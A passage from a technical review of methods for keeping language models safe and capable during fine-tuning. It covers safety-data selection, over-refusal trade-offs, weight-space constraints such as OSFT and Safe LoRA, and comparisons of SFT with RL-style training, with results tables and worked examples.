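Most of the benefit comes from the first 250 examples, or 1.2% of the mix. Careful selection helps most at around 150 examples and makes little difference from 500 onwards. It mainly reduces the number of examples needed, which matters because Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal rises with that number. Selection also helped models that already had safety training. With 50 examples, it lowered harmfulness in Llama 3 Instruct from 1.28 to 1.14.

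### Safety data written by the model

The natural examples to replay are the ones the original developer used, but few developers publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had the model write substitutes. They told the model that it had refused a request in some area, such as theft or cybercrime, and asked it to repeat the request. They also wrote the first few words of its reply, so that the model would continue with the request itself. They did this 512 times for each of 38 areas, then removed near-duplicates, oddities and off-topic requests.

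The model then answered its own requests. A second model, WildGuard, flagged the unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total. For each of these, the researchers told the first model that the request was harmful and had it write a refusal. They called these cases difficult and the rest easy, and drew equal numbers of each where they had enough. The process took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

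Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks in maths, common sense and medicine, with safety data making up 10% of each mix. They compared their own safety data with two public sets, Aegis and BeaverTails, from which they had removed answers labelled unsafe. The figures are percentages of harmful responses, averaged over four sets of test prompts. Those for the fine-tuned models are also averaged over the five tasks.

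| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP left every model safer than it was before fine-tuning. OLMo 2 is the only model in the group with published training data, and its original safety examples gave 0.60%, slightly worse than the substitute. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's score on a test of pronouns fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

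Fang and colleagues present the method as a way of replaying old safety training, but in Llama 3 most of the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse requests it used to answer. The harmful response rate was 6.28% with no safety data and 5.91% with safety data that used the model's unedited answers. Dropping the unsafe answers reduced the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals reduced it to 0.58%.

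The gain in safety may include some refusals of reasonable requests. One of Llama 3's own requests was for help describing a murder scene in a crime novel. Fang and colleagues count the model's willingness to help as a safety failure, though many novelists would consider the request reasonable. They measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal, and they used WildGuard both to select the answers to rewrite and to judge the final results.

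More safety data did not always help. After maths training, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses to one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when safety examples made up 30% of the mix instead of 10%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data added noise. The difficult cases may also have run out, so that easy ones made up the rest.

### Why random examples can make things worse

In the GR-SAP experiments, BeaverTails raised Llama 3's rate of harmful responses fivefold. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found the same problem with much less safety data, one safety example for every 100 task examples. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on seven tasks, including maths, medicine, programming and translation. The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

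| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

An example from BeaverTails suggests why. The user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs and starts to suggest ways of serving him a new one. Llama 3 already refused this request, so training on that answer would teach it to comply.

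DataRx looks for the opposite case, where the data set contains a clear refusal and the model does not yet refuse. It first records the model's internal activations for 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, and averages each group at every layer. The refusal score of a request-and-answer pair *d* is then

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\cos(h^l(d), C^l_{\text{refuse}}) - \cos(h^l(d), C^l_{\text{comply}})\big]$$

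where *L* is the number of layers, *h<sup>l</sup>*(*d*) is the activation at layer *l*, and the two *C* terms are the group averages. A high score means that the pair looks more like a refusal than like compliance. For each request, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the answer in the data set, and keeps the examples with the largest difference.

When Llama 3 was asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, it called the question intriguing before warning that this was illegal. Its answer scored −0.10 and the data set's refusal scored 0.14, a difference of 0.24 that put the example near the top of the ranking. When the model was asked how to rob the Louvre, it refused outright. Its refusal scored 0.17, slightly above the data set's 0.15, so that example adds nothing.

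To test this idea separately, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those already refused. This fits how the SFT loss works, since training on a refusal the model already gives with near certainty barely changes its weights until that certainty weakens.

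Much of DataRx's advantage on BeaverTails probably comes from a simple filter that keeps only refusals of harmful requests, whereas random selection also includes answers like the one about the bugs. Behaviour-aware sampling applies the same filter without looking at the model's own answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it cut Llama 3's attack success on BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, about two thirds of the improvement that DataRx achieved. With Aegis, the two methods were less than two points apart on Llama 3, at 6.0% and 4.3%. A company that can't examine a model's activations could get a good part of the benefit by reading its safety examples and discarding any that don't contain a refusal.

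Selection can also improve model-written data. When Zhang and colleagues applied DataRx to examples from GR-SAP, the attack success rate against Llama 3 fell from 12.0% with random selection to 3.4%. Mistral improved much less, from 53.7% to 50.3%, so 1% of safety data may be too little for a model that starts with weak refusals.

### Keeping the model from refusing too much

Choosing better examples does not remove the risk of over-refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the mixes that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in two Llama 3 models trained on harmful prompts chosen for their difficulty. Compared with training on a random half of the prompts, training on the hardest half improved either attack success or over-refusal but worsened the other.

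Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is a more promising remedy. In the same experiments, adding one such request for every harmful one restored a good part of the lost helpfulness, though attack success also rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The company's training set might pair a refusal to help someone hack a customer's account with a helpful answer about killing a frozen checkout process.

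The amount of ordinary data matters as well. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal nearly doubled in a small Brazilian Portuguese model when its developers expanded the refusals to 1,539 examples without adding general data, and the share of general data in the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, but the model still turned away some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of good answers to such questions. Development tests used only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A few hundred refusals among 10,000 tool calls are a much smaller share of the mix, but tool calls give the model little practice in answering ordinary questions that sound alarming.

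### Examples protect what they cover

Bianchi and colleagues found early evidence that safety examples give limited protection against requests phrased differently. When the safety examples were written as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the model complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than when the examples were written as instructions, even though both forms ask for the same thing.

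Harmful examples in the task data can overwhelm the safety examples too. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify news articles, using data that contained 10% harmful examples. Even with 500 safety examples added, the model had a harmfulness score of 84.5 on one test, compared with 1.0 under a better defence.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, show that a company can't always avoid that by filtering its data, because good advice in one setting can be bad advice in another. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 questions and answers about topics such as research data, where keeping and sharing information is good practice. One answer advised a wildlife survey to preserve its raw sound recordings, including background noise. They then asked the models about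 personal data.

One question was whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's answer stressed consent. Afterwards, its answer recommended keeping the raw recordings, noting that background noise can reveal when people are at home. Across the models, the share of bad answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In a second experiment, the models were trained on choosing animals by sex for breeding, which is normal on a farm, and then tested on equal treatment of men and women. The share of bad answers rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

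Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 research questions, and separately tried Bianchi and colleagues' full set of 2,483. Neither reliably reduced the privacy failures, even when safety examples outnumbered research questions four to one. Standard safety tests could easily miss the problem, because the damage stayed mostly within one subject and scores on three general tests hardly changed. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broadly harmful behaviour.

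Bakman and colleagues trace the failure to how the models represent the questions. If training changes a weight matrix by Δ*W*, its output for an input *h* changes by *h*Δ*W*, so similar inputs produce similar changes in output. The models represented questions about research data and questions about personal data similarly, so training moved the answers to both towards "keep the data".

A small example shows why general refusals would not prevent this. Suppose each question is a list of three numbers, and the change in the model's tendency to say "keep the data" is the dot product of that list and three trainable weights, all starting at zero.

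| Question | Representation | Change training should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Research recordings | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Burglary | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Household recordings | (0.9, 0.44, 0) | 0 |

Training on the research question alone gives weights of (1, 0, 0). That changes the household answer by 0.9, almost as much as it changes the research answer. Adding the burglary question changes nothing, because the third weight is already zero. Adding the household question makes training use the second number, which is the only one that distinguishes the two kinds of recording. Weights of about (1, −2.05, 0) then give the right result for all three questions.

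The experiments support this account. When Bakman and colleagues took the average change that fine-tuning had made to the research questions and applied it to privacy questions in the original model, that model began to give bad answers. Making the two kinds of question less similar during training reduced the failures in most cases. But this also left the models with a higher loss on the training answers (1.32 compared with 0.94), so some of the improvement may have come from the models learning less.

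Adding examples that match the failure worked well here. Mixing 50 good answers to privacy questions into the 1,000 research examples brought bad answers back to the original rate. For equal treatment of men and women, 25 examples were enough. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 and the Llama models only 10. Fifty matched examples were thus more effective than 4,000 general ones, which had not restored the original rate. However, the matched examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions, which probably made the task easier. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a related approach for medicine that uses a set of safe examples checked by clinicians to select more.

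For the support assistant, a matched example might be a caller who gives someone else's order number and asks for the delivery address. The assistant should check who is asking, but thousands of training examples teach it to look up whatever order number it receives. This risk is easy to foresee, but Bakman and colleagues found a less obvious one in Dolly, a popular public instruction set. Dolly contains harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on 391 of these made models more willing to say which group of job applicants an employer should avoid.

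## The case for constraining the direction of updates

Safety examples mainly protect the behaviour they cover, and no developer can write examples of everything worth keeping. Some researchers therefore try to protect the model by constraining changes to its weights. They argue that if safety or old knowledge depends on certain directions in weight space, training can avoid changes along those directions while still allowing changes along others. These methods restrict which directions an update can use, unlike LoRA, which limits only their number.

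### Elastic weight consolidation

An early version of the idea is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

θ<sub>i</sub>\* is the value of weight *i* after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F<sub>i</sub>*, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old task's answers with respect to that weight. Weights that strongly affect the old answers are expensive to move, while the others can change almost freely.

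The penalty estimates the damage to the old task. At a minimum of the old loss the gradient is zero, so a small change Δθ raises that loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries, so EWC approximates only its diagonal and treats each weight separately.

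That shortcut ignores how weights combine to affect the loss. Suppose the old loss is ½(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>)² and both weights start at zero. Moving them by (1, −1) leaves the loss unchanged, while moving them by (1, 1) raises it by 2. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 1 in both cases. A method that works with directions can distinguish the two moves.

### Away from a direction, or onto it

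Newer methods replace the penalty with a projection, but they use it in two opposite ways. Take an update of (3, 4) and let the first axis be the special direction, with *u* = (1, 0):

$$\text{away: } \Delta - uu^{\top}\Delta = (0, 4) \qquad\qquad \text{onto: } uu^{\top}\Delta = (3, 0)$$

Projecting an update away from a direction makes sense if that direction holds something the model has already learned and the update might overwrite. Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) does this with the directions that matter most to the existing model. Projecting onto a direction makes sense if movement along it is harmless and movement elsewhere is suspect. Safe LoRA does this with the directions that separate a safety-trained model from one without safety training. Doing both with the same direction would reduce the update to zero, so it matters which one a "safety subspace" method uses.

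### OSFT: writing in the weak directions

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, start from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. OSFT freezes the strongest parts, on the theory that they hold the existing knowledge, and uses the weakest for the new task. In its basic form, it removes from each gradient *G* the component that connects protected inputs to protected outputs:

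$$G' = G - U U^{\top} G\, V V^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* and *V* are the protected output and input directions. If a 2 × 2 gradient is written in the matrix's singular directions with entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the first direction is protected, this constraint sets only *a* to zero. The practical version is stricter because it trains only the weak parts and keeps them at right angles to the frozen ones, so only *d* can change.

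Nayak and colleagues connect this to the curvature formula above. They can't compute *H* for a large model, but they cite evidence that the steepest directions of *H* tend to align with the strongest singular directions of the weights. Li and colleagues' repair experiments with adapters also give this premise some support, since restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones.

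The premise doesn't hold equally well for every matrix. Nayak and colleagues removed 99% of the singular directions from one feedforward matrix of IBM's Granite 8B without lowering benchmark performance. But when they removed 10% from attention key matrices, the average score fell in 9 of 12 trials. A weak direction may also be essential to a skill the model rarely uses.

In the OSFT experiments, models learned tasks one after another. The first two columns of scores below come from T5-Large, an older model, and the last two from Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, a series of eight tasks including coding, arithmetic and summarising meetings. Backward transfer is the average change in earlier tasks' scores between when the model learned each task and the end of the series.

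| Method | Short series of text classification | 15 tasks | TRACE | Backward transfer on TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 28.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% | −8.3 |
| EWC | 50.3% | 45.1% | – | – |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% | – | – |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% | 41.3% | −6.2 |
| OSFT | 75.9% | 71.3% | 48.4% | −7.1 |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0% | 76.5% | 52.3% | – |

O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and pushes it to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. OSFT clearly beat O-LoRA only on TRACE, where its advantage came from learning more, since it also forgot slightly more. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning forgot only 1.2 points more than OSFT. Its low final score mostly reflects poor learning, since the figures imply that it averaged about 30% on each task just after training on it, against 55% for OSFT. Separate models fine-tuned on one task each averaged 57.6%, so the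 sequential baseline may have had unsuitable settings, or earlier tasks may have damaged its ability to learn later ones.

Nayak and colleagues also varied each method's main settings and drew Pareto frontiers for TRACE, and OSFT had the best one. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) independently tested OSFT and a related adapter method, OPLoRA, on four subjects. Both forgot less than SFT, although the paper's own method retained more than either.

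That newer method projects the finished weight change instead of the gradient. The difference matters because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can reintroduce movement along a protected direction. For example, a gradient of (2, −1, −1) has no component along the protected direction (1, 1, 1), but Adam's first step would be proportional to (1, −1, −1), which has one.

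### A maths score that fell from 29% to 2%

Red Hat, the software company where several of OSFT's developers work, promoted the method in a July 2026 article. According to the article, researchers in the OSFT paper trained a model on eight new tasks without protection, and its score on school maths fell from 29% to 2%. The OSFT paper contains no such experiment. The figures match a result in *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the eight-task benchmark. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2-chat model dropped from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a school maths test, after training on those tasks.

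The OSFT paper does report a large drop on the same maths test with the protection switched on. These are the scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after learning the TRACE tasks with OSFT.

| Test | Before | After OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 26.1% | 7.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 40.2% | 34.2% |
| Questions in several languages (TyDi QA) | 23.5% | 35.8% |
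| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 70.5% | 76.6% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.2% | 77.6% |

OSFT kept or improved four of the six abilities but lost most of the maths ability. Nayak and colleagues attribute the loss to training data that lacks worked reasoning. Their explanation is plausible because Shi and colleagues found that training on short answers made models answer everything briefly, and a model that stops writing out its working will do badly at maths.

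The freezing schedule may also have contributed. One of the two schedules that Nayak and colleagues recommend freezes a share (*i* − 1)/*n* of the directions for task *i* in a series of *n*, so it freezes nothing during the first task, when training can do the most damage to the original model. Over eight tasks, this leaves an average of 56% of the directions trainable, the figure they give for their main TRACE setting.

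Red Hat also writes that OSFT slightly improved the earlier TRACE tasks. This claim probably comes from the 2025 version of *Sculpting Subspaces*, which printed the backward transfer as +7.1. The conference version has −7.1. The minus sign is correct, because all seven earlier tasks lost between 3 and 12 points in that version's individual scores.

The safety results are mixed. When judges compared the OSFT model's answers on safety with those of the original Llama model, OSFT won 18% of the comparisons, lost 4% and tied the rest. But ordinary full fine-tuning lost only 2%, so there was little damage for OSFT to prevent. In another test, on Mistral 7B, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 71.8 after further training with OSFT. A rival method that trains only selected weights did worse, at 63.4. Instruction-following scores fell by only 0.4 to 4.3 points in the same experiments.

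OSFT is also sensitive to how much it freezes. Its second schedule sets the frozen share for each layer, freezing more of the layers whose outputs resemble their inputs. On the short series of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 79.6% with the recommended settings. Halving those settings cut the average to 51.5%, and freezing nearly everything cut it to 48.0%. Without the projection that keeps the trained parts separate from the frozen ones, the average was 31.2%.

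### Safe LoRA, step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, aim at safety alone. Their method needs no data and no extra training, only the weights of two published models: a base model, which merely continues text, and the chat model that its developer made from it. For each layer, the difference between them is the alignment matrix:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

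The next step builds a projection onto the directions that *V* uses:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

After ordinary LoRA training, Safe LoRA computes the cosine similarity between each layer's update Δ*W* and its projected version. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the projected version replaces the original. With τ = 0.35, the update (3, 4) would stay unchanged, because its similarity to its projection (3, 0) is 0.6. The update (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.24 to its projection (1, 0), so Safe LoRA would replace it with that projection.

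Hsu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three data sets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, and the harmless Alpaca instructions. They compared it with adding ten safety examples to the training data. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. They measured quality by overlap with reference summaries for the dialogue data, and by a conversation score out of 10 for the other two data sets.

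| Training data | Method | Quality | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 6.31 (summaries: 34%) | 1.06 |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 |
| | LoRA with safety examples | 5.74 | 1.06 |
| | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 |
| Summaries and harmful examples | LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 |
| | LoRA with safety examples | 50.2% | 1.32 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 |
| Alpaca | LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 |
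| | LoRA with safety examples | 5.64 | 2.04 |
| | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 |

The summary result is the most useful for a developer because the model kept nearly all of its gain while harmfulness fell by half. Safe LoRA had to change only seven layers, about 11% of the total. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it had to change about 35%, and the ten safety examples did slightly better on harmfulness, scoring 1.24 against Safe LoRA's 1.27. Safe LoRA beat the safety examples by a wide margin on Alpaca, but ten examples among 50,000 is hardly a fair test of safety-data mixing, since Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds among 20,000.

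The mathematics gives reason to doubt the explanation for why Safe LoRA works. A projection ignores sign, so it keeps movement towards the unaligned model as much as movement towards the aligned one. An update of −*V*, which would undo the alignment training completely, has a similarity of exactly 1, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. If *V* is a square matrix of full rank, the formula for Ĉ gives the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing.

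In practice Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster approximation:

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

The approximation is about 250 times as fast to compute as the exact formula, and it gave a lower harmfulness score on the harmful data (1.06 against 1.18). But it isn't a true projection, because its effect depends on the size of *V*. If *V* is (0.1, 0), the exact formula turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), while the approximation turns it into (0.3, 0).

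Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking updates. On the harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the model scored almost the same as the original. Deleting the update would also achieve this. In Huang and colleagues' adapter tests, shrinking whole updates also helped retention, without using a safety direction. The summary experiment is harder to explain this way because most layers kept their full updates, but deleting the updates in the seven projected layers would be a useful control. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' retest, the safest setting also erased most of the new maths ability.

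### Building the constraint into training

Safe LoRA edits an update after training, so it may remove part of the update that other layers have come to depend on. SaLoRA and AsFT apply their constraints during training, so the optimizer can search for a solution that satisfies them.

SaLoRA works with activations. It finds the directions that a layer's outputs occupy when the model reads safety prompts, then keeps the adapter's output at right angles to them. If the columns of *U* are those directions, the constraint amounts to

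$$\Delta W' = (I - UU^{\top})\,\Delta W, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad U^{\top}\Delta W' x = 0 \ \text{ for every input } x$$

The adapter then can't change that layer's output along the protected directions for any prompt. This is the "away" design, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4).

AsFT, like Safe LoRA, uses the difference between aligned and unaligned weights as its direction, and it keeps each training step close to that direction. If the direction lay along the first axis, a step of (0.3, 0.4) would become something near (0.3, 0). AsFT shares Safe LoRA's weakness when a step points backwards along the direction.

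The published results don't show which design is better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the tests of SaLoRA and Safe LoRA differed in the layers adapted, the training settings, the harmful questions and the judges.

### Can safety directions be separated from useful ones?

All three safety methods are based on the assumption that some directions matter specifically to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They took the difference between each aligned model and its base model, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked the directions in that difference by strength. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers.

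The first experiment compared keeping only the part of each update in the strongest alignment directions with keeping only the part in an equal number of random directions. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with harmfulness again graded from 1 to 5.

| Share of directions kept | Maths, alignment directions | Maths, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
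|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 20% | 20% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 24% | 23% | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| 75% | 28% | 28% | 2.90 | 2.57 |
| All | 30% | 30% | 3.41 | 3.41 |

Keeping the part of a harmful update that lies in the alignment directions left the model more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size, which counts against the "onto" design. A projection that ignores sign could easily cause this.

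Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions simply amplify whatever the model is learning. The results for the 1-billion-weight Llama model fit this well. With a quarter of the directions kept, the alignment directions roughly doubled both the maths gain and the rise in harmfulness, compared with random directions. In Llama 2 7B, however, they made much more difference to harmfulness than to maths, so they may carry some information specific to safety.

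In the second experiment, which tested the "away" design, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but maths accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady in the two models they checked, so neither a general collapse nor over-refusal explains the result.

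Next they measured how far different updates share the same main directions. If *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> hold the main directions of two updates, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> in number, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top} Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

which is 0 for updates at right angles and 1 when one set of directions contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should overlap most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. That pair never had the highest overlap in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates shared more. But those two also started from the same model and used the same training procedure, which could account for some of their similarity.

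The last experiment compared activations and had a similar result. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from maths prompts.

These overlap scores could miss a very narrow safety direction. If two updates had 100 main directions each and shared only one, that direction would add just 0.01 to the score. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

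Ponkshe and colleagues accept those findings but argue that they are not enough to justify the defences. A direction that controls refusal in one fixed model may not be the only one involved, and its role may change once fine-tuning alters the weights. They also cite two studies in which freezing the weights identified as important to safety during fine-tuning did not keep the models safe.

For example, suppose a model refuses whenever *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is positive, with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0. A harmful request with *x* = (1, 1) scores 1, so the model refuses it. Freezing *w*<sub>1</sub>, the only weight contributing to the score at first, doesn't stop fine-tuning from moving *w*<sub>2</sub> to −2. The score then drops to −1 and the model complies.

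## Whether the advantage of RL survives careful tuning of supervised training

Lowering the learning rate is simpler than constraining the direction of updates, and several studies suggest that it closes much of the gap between SFT and RL. If SFT forgets because its training answers come from outside the model, a lower learning rate should not prevent the forgetting. The forgetting may instead come from researchers running SFT too aggressively, in which case the comparisons that favour RL partly measured a poor baseline.

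### Chen's comparisons with gentler SFT

Joshi and colleagues reran four of the comparisons in which Chen and colleagues had found heavy forgetting. They first trained Llama models with SFT, using a batch size of 128 and the learning rates in Chen and colleagues' released code, and the forgetting reappeared. They then changed only the learning rate and batch size, and measured forgetting on five other tests, two of them on safety. The results are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

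| Model and new task | Original SFT: gain | Drop | Gentler SFT: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-following | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

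Gentler SFT removed at least four fifths of the drop in every case. It also learned more general knowledge than SFT with the original, aggressive settings, and in the 8-billion-weight model it matched GRPO on that task. But in the smaller model, GRPO forgot less in both tests and also learned more general knowledge. GRPO was run with only one setting per case, so tuning might have improved its results.

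Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, but their released script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Joshi and colleagues adopted. At the lower rate, with smaller batches, the larger Llama model forgot very little, so Chen and colleagues probably used the script's rate for their published result.

Joshi and colleagues left out the Countdown puzzle because the published SFT answers for it contain no reasoning. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to think before answering, and RL allowed it to do so. RL's largest lead in gain may therefore be partly due to the lack of reasoning in the SFT answers.

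### The lower rate that missed its target

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection about learning rates. In the test mentioned earlier, they cut the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and did not reach their target accuracy, even after ten passes through the data.

That test covered only Self-SFT, which trains on the original model's own correct answers. It also tried only two learning rates, one ten times the other. Joshi and colleagues' gentler setting for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 2 × 10⁻⁵, falls between those two rates.

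Batch size matters too, because the model updates its weights once per batch. Each pass through the data makes eight times as many updates with batches of 16 examples as with batches of 128, so two passes with the smaller batches make 1.6 times as many updates as ten passes with the larger ones. Chen and colleagues may have paired a low learning rate with too few updates.

Their result still has some support. When Joshi and colleagues gave the model a third pass through chemistry questions at a low learning rate, it learned slightly more, but less than it did from two passes at a higher rate.

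### Self-distillation as a stand-in for RL

Joshi and colleagues mainly compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). SDFT trains the model on its own answers but needs only demonstrations, not a program to check correctness.

Suppose the company has one demonstration of the right call for order 5512. The model first acts as a student, seeing only the customer's question and writing an answer. A second copy acts as the teacher. It sees the same question along with the demonstration, and a prompt asks it to respond in its own way. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

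$$L_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\Big]$$

Here *ŷ* is an answer sampled from the student, and *q<sub>t</sub>* and *p<sub>t</sub>* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for its token *t*, given the tokens before it. If the teacher gives `find_order` a probability of 95% and an invented name 5%, while the student gives them 40% and 60%, that token contributes about 0.70 to the loss. After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% or 5% of the way towards the student's.

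The teacher is useful because a demonstration in the prompt changes the model's answers less than SFT does. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% with the demonstration. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues also show that a version of SDFT with the KL reversed is equivalent to RL with the reward

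$$r(x,y,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where *c* is the demonstration. An answer earns a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model much more likely to give it. In practice the forward version worked better, and that is the one Joshi and colleagues tested.

SDFT is an imperfect substitute for RL. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT pulls the student all the way to the teacher, which favours learning over retention. RL has no such teacher, so results from SDFT are more direct evidence about the value of on-policy data than about the value of RL.

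### Tuning for gain and retention together

Developers usually pick the training run with the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead picked the run with the highest value of

$$U = \text{gain} - \text{forgetting}$$

so that a point lost on earlier tests cancels a point gained on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool calls and questions from the US bar exam for lawyers. For SFT they tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and for SDFT they tried each of these with two teacher speeds. They measured forgetting across their nine categories of ability and safety. These are the results for the selected settings, averaged over three seeds.

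| New task | SFT gain | SFT forgetting | SDFT gain | SDFT forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

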